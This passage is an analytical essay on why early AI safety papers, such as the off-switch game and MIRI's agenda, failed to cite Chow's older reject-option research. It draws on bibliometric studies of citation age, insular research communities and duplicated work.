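In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist, used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for findings that anyone could read but nobody had put together. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes his method. He took two groups of papers, one connecting A with B and the other connecting B with C, written by researchers unaware of each other's work. He then searched the titles in both groups for shared terms, which could suggest an unnoticed connection between A and C. He used this method to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, and magnesium with migraine. Laboratory and clinical studies later confirmed his predictions, according to *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface*, which describes software built on the method.

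*The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997), which traces who took up Swanson's ideas, calls the literatures he studied "bibliographically noninteractive". This means that the two sets of articles have no papers or authors in common and few citations between them. Reject-option research and AI safety come close to meeting these criteria, but Madras and colleagues cited both in 2017. They also differ from Swanson's examples in what a reader would gain by combining them, because each of his literatures held half of a new result, while Chow and the off-switch paper contain much the same result.

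Differences in vocabulary could have hidden the older work, but they do not fully explain the missing citations. A search for "inductive ambiguity identification", Taylor and colleagues' name for their problem, would not have returned papers on rejecting characters. It would not have returned KWIK or conformal prediction either, yet Taylor and colleagues found both. Shared words did not reliably lead to a citation, since Liaw and Plaut put "abstention" in their title and still did not cite Chow.

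The explanation is more plausible for the off-switch paper, which describes its problem in terms of incentives, switches and a robot's uncertainty about what a human wants. Those terms don't suggest a connection to character recognition.

Even closely related fields can have little contact with each other. A reward model scores a language model's output to train the model, and an evaluation metric scores the output to measure its quality. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, sampled up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per field per year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the citations went from one field to the other, and the two had developed different terms for the same methods. Both fields were publishing at the same time, so the missing citations were not a case of forgetting an old literature.

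Gehrmann identified a paper's field from words such as "metric" and "reward" in its title or abstract. This method would miss relevant papers that used other words, so the true share of cross-citations could be somewhat higher.

### Separate venues and training

Much early safety work appeared outside journals and academic conferences. Jessica Taylor, for example, gave the 2016 MIRI talk to a general audience at an effective altruism conference. For newer work on her problem, the written version refers readers to essays by Paul Christiano and to posts by Taylor and Ryan Carey on a research forum. A specialist in reject options was unlikely to see any of these, let alone review them.

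Network studies show that researchers do form closed groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked co-authors and sorted them by the keywords in their work. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about half if the authors had mixed at random. Only 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups.

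The 83.1 per cent figure probably describes only part of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were within their own group. That works out to about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between the groups, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83.1 per cent, are within a group. This calculation leaves out researchers who wrote on both subjects, although they made up 51 per cent of the network's authors. The specialists are divided, but the field as a whole is less divided than the 83.1 per cent suggests.

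This study compares safety with ethics, not with reject-option research, so it doesn't measure the gap in question. It also excludes preprints, forum posts and everything before 2020. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citation because they considered it a more direct sign of engagement.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as "citation homophily". This is a small error, but errors like it make citations poor evidence of careful reading. The paper also points out that a network can show that two communities are insular, but not whether their aims conflict.

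A related possibility is that safety researchers read too little outside computer science. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these citations, 81.8 per cent went to computer science, 7.6 per cent to linguistics and 2.8 per cent to mathematics. The paper's diversity index, the chance that two randomly drawn citations go to different fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

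The early safety papers do not fit that description, since they cite econometrics, contract theory and philosophy. Besides, by 2010 much of the research on rejection was part of computer science, so a study that counts computer science as one field could not detect this gap.

The reference lists contradict the prediction about training more directly. MIRI stood furthest from mainstream machine learning, yet it discussed KWIK, conformal prediction and active learning in detail in its agenda. The off-switch paper, from a university group in Berkeley, cited none of the eight names.

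### A habit of citing recent work

Chow's second paper was 46 years old when the two safety agendas appeared in 2016, and AI researchers mostly cite newer work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62 per cent of their citations were to work from the preceding five years. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30 per cent in 2014, then fell to 17.5 per cent by 2021.

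*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. The table gives the average age in years of the works cited in five of those fields.

| Field | 2013 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| NLP | 10.9 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
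| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

The average age of references in artificial intelligence looks unusually high in 2013, since it fell to 12.2 years in 2014. But it also dropped by about two-fifths between 2014 and 2022, while references in statistics grew older.

Nguyen and Eger attribute the trend to the speed of these fields, in which new results quickly replace old ones. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled 20 fields from a database of about 240 million papers and found that many had begun to cite old work less, with the sharpest falls in NLP and machine learning. They argue that growth in the number of papers does not explain the change, because it remains after they adjust for volume. But they adjust by dividing the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers. This result falls whenever a field grows, even if its references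 stay the same age, so it cannot rule out growth as a cause. In computer science between 2010 and 2020, years with more papers also tended to have younger references.

Authors may have an incentive to cite recent work. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers rated papers with older references lower for empirical novelty, but that the age of references made almost no difference to ratings for technical novelty. A theorist would therefore have lost little by citing Chow. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that references in industry-funded papers became steadily more recent between 2018 and 2022, but the first safety agendas were published before then.

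A preference for recent papers cannot explain which papers the safety researchers chose. KWIK, which they cited, was eight years old in 2016, close to the average age of a reference in machine learning. Bartlett and Wegkamp's paper on rejection was the same age, and El-Yaniv and Wiener's was two years younger, but neither agenda cited either paper. Safety researchers also cited papers from other fields dating back to 1901, so they did not avoid old work in general.

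Language models may now be changing citation habits. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared references chosen by models and by human authors, and found that the models tended to choose older work than people did, even among papers published before 2024. If authors accept such suggestions, a reference to Chow in a new paper will be weaker evidence that anyone read his work.

### Absorption into common knowledge

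An idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* gives the example of Charles David Keeling, who measured the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Google Scholar had 1,150 records that mentioned the "Keeling curve", and writers often use a name like this without citing the original paper.

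Researchers on rejection still cite Chow, although they know his rule best and should have been the first to stop if this had happened to him. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits his 1970 paper with the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on labelling the parts of an image, cites the same paper for the reject option. These papers also show that a field that strongly prefers recent work can keep citing an old paper if each new paper copies the reference from the last.

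Obliteration is a better explanation for why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the theorem on the value of information without citing a source. They may have absorbed the decision theory behind Chow's rule in the same way, without coming across the rule.

### What the reference lists cannot separate

The citations to KWIK and conformal prediction don't fit well with most of these explanations, because in both cases safety researchers found technical work from outside their own circle, under an unfamiliar name, and credited it. In her 2016 talk, Taylor introduced KWIK as existing work before she described MIRI's own approach, a Bayesian learner whose starting assumptions need only contain a "grain of truth". Nothing in her account suggests that she wanted to hide a predecessor.

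The cited and uncited work may differ in the question each researcher started with. Taylor and colleagues asked which hypotheses still fit the data, a question that soon leads to KWIK and active learning. A researcher would arrive at Chow by asking how bad a mistake is compared with a consultation. This difference would explain their choice of citations better than age, venue or vocabulary does, but it doesn't explain the omission of El-Yaniv and Wiener, who also worked with hypotheses that still fit the data.

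For the off-switch paper, the reference lists do not show whether the authors reached the idea independently or searched for earlier work and failed to find it. In both cases they would use their own terms and omit Chow. The lists also do not show whether an author knew Chow's rule and considered it irrelevant. Drafts, correspondence or an interview might settle this, but a finished paper rarely records what its authors looked for and did not find.

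### Whether the gap did harm

In work related to the reject option, the clearest damage from missing citations occurred within machine learning. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found four separate groups of researchers trying to detect a classifier's errors. One ranked answers by confidence, one looked for unfamiliar inputs, one measured uncertainty and one studied selective classification. Each group had its own tests, which often excluded the other groups' methods. Three closely related methods had never been compared with one another.

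When Jaeger and colleagues ran the methods on the same image data sets, the simplest one did best overall. It rejects an image if the classifier's highest output probability is low, which is Chow's procedure with the network's raw output in place of the true posterior. It is not always the best method, as the eye-disease study by Leibig and colleagues showed. But researchers had worked for years on more elaborate scores without a fair comparison with this obvious one.

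Some of the tests also repeated an old mistake. They measured how well a confidence score separates wrong answers from right ones, but not how many answers were wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 5 images in 100 wrong, and a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one 60 per cent of the time. If a change to the classifier adds 10 more errors, all with very low confidence, that figure rises to about 87 per cent. The method appears better, although the classifier makes three times as many errors. The Social Security Administration avoided this mistake by limiting both errors and rejects.

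Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the error rate on accepted cases over all possible thresholds, a measure that already existed in selective classification. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for businesses, uses this measure and credits Chow with the optimal reject rule. It also treats human review as part of the system under test, with its own cost.

Gehrmann found a similar waste in research on reward models. A paper introducing a benchmark for judging translations had concluded that the benchmark's harder cases needed more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested one that was three years old and far smaller than the language models on the benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, it chose the better version 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o. For English into German, it nearly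 matched the best model, but it did much worse on translations into English.

An equally clear case of harm to AI safety is harder to find. The best candidate is the penalty for asking, which Chow included from the start and the off-switch game left out. Freedman and Gleave addressed it in 2022, but a reader of Chow might have added it in 2016. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues may have left it out to keep the model small, so the six-year delay does not prove that the missing citation held anyone back.

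Even researchers who cited Chow would not have learned the practical lessons from him, because those were in procurement documents and government surveys. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* cites him but still raises the question of whether a machine should reject single pixels, patches or whole images. Buyers of page readers had already faced the same question with characters and lines.

Merton doubted that duplication is always wasteful. A published discovery can get "lost in the noise of the great information system" of science, and someone then has to make it again before others can use it. Independent repetition also helps to confirm a result. By this reasoning, the off-switch game helped AI safety even where it repeated Chow, because it brought the idea to readers who would not have read a paper on character recognition. The argument is weaker for the four groups that Jaeger and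 colleagues studied, because they tested their methods separately and so nobody could learn which worked best.

### A deliberate repair

In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to reconnect the two literatures. They complain that earlier writers treated the connection as an informal analogy, dealt with only one aspect of safety at a time, or left both subjects too general. They instead write down a definition from each field and check whether one can be converted into the other. Researchers can exchange methods between the fields when the definitions match, and even when they don't, a method for handling one kind of shift may still serve a particular safety goal.

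In one of their examples, Liu, Tang and colleagues treat individual selection bias and data pruning as versions of one problem. In what they call individual selection bias, the mix of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. Data pruning means training on a small part of a data set in the hope of doing well on all of it, and the pruned set also has a different mix of inputs from the full one. Researchers correct for selection bias by giving some examples more weight, and they prune by discarding examples, so techniques for scoring examples developed for one could be used for the other.

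The match is useful, but it is only loosely related to safety. Liu, Tang and colleagues treat data pruning as a safety issue because cheaper training lets more people examine AI systems. The four areas of safety they cover are security, fairness, trustworthiness and wider access to AI. They do not cover shutdown or deference to human operators, so their survey does not connect Chow's work to the off-switch game.
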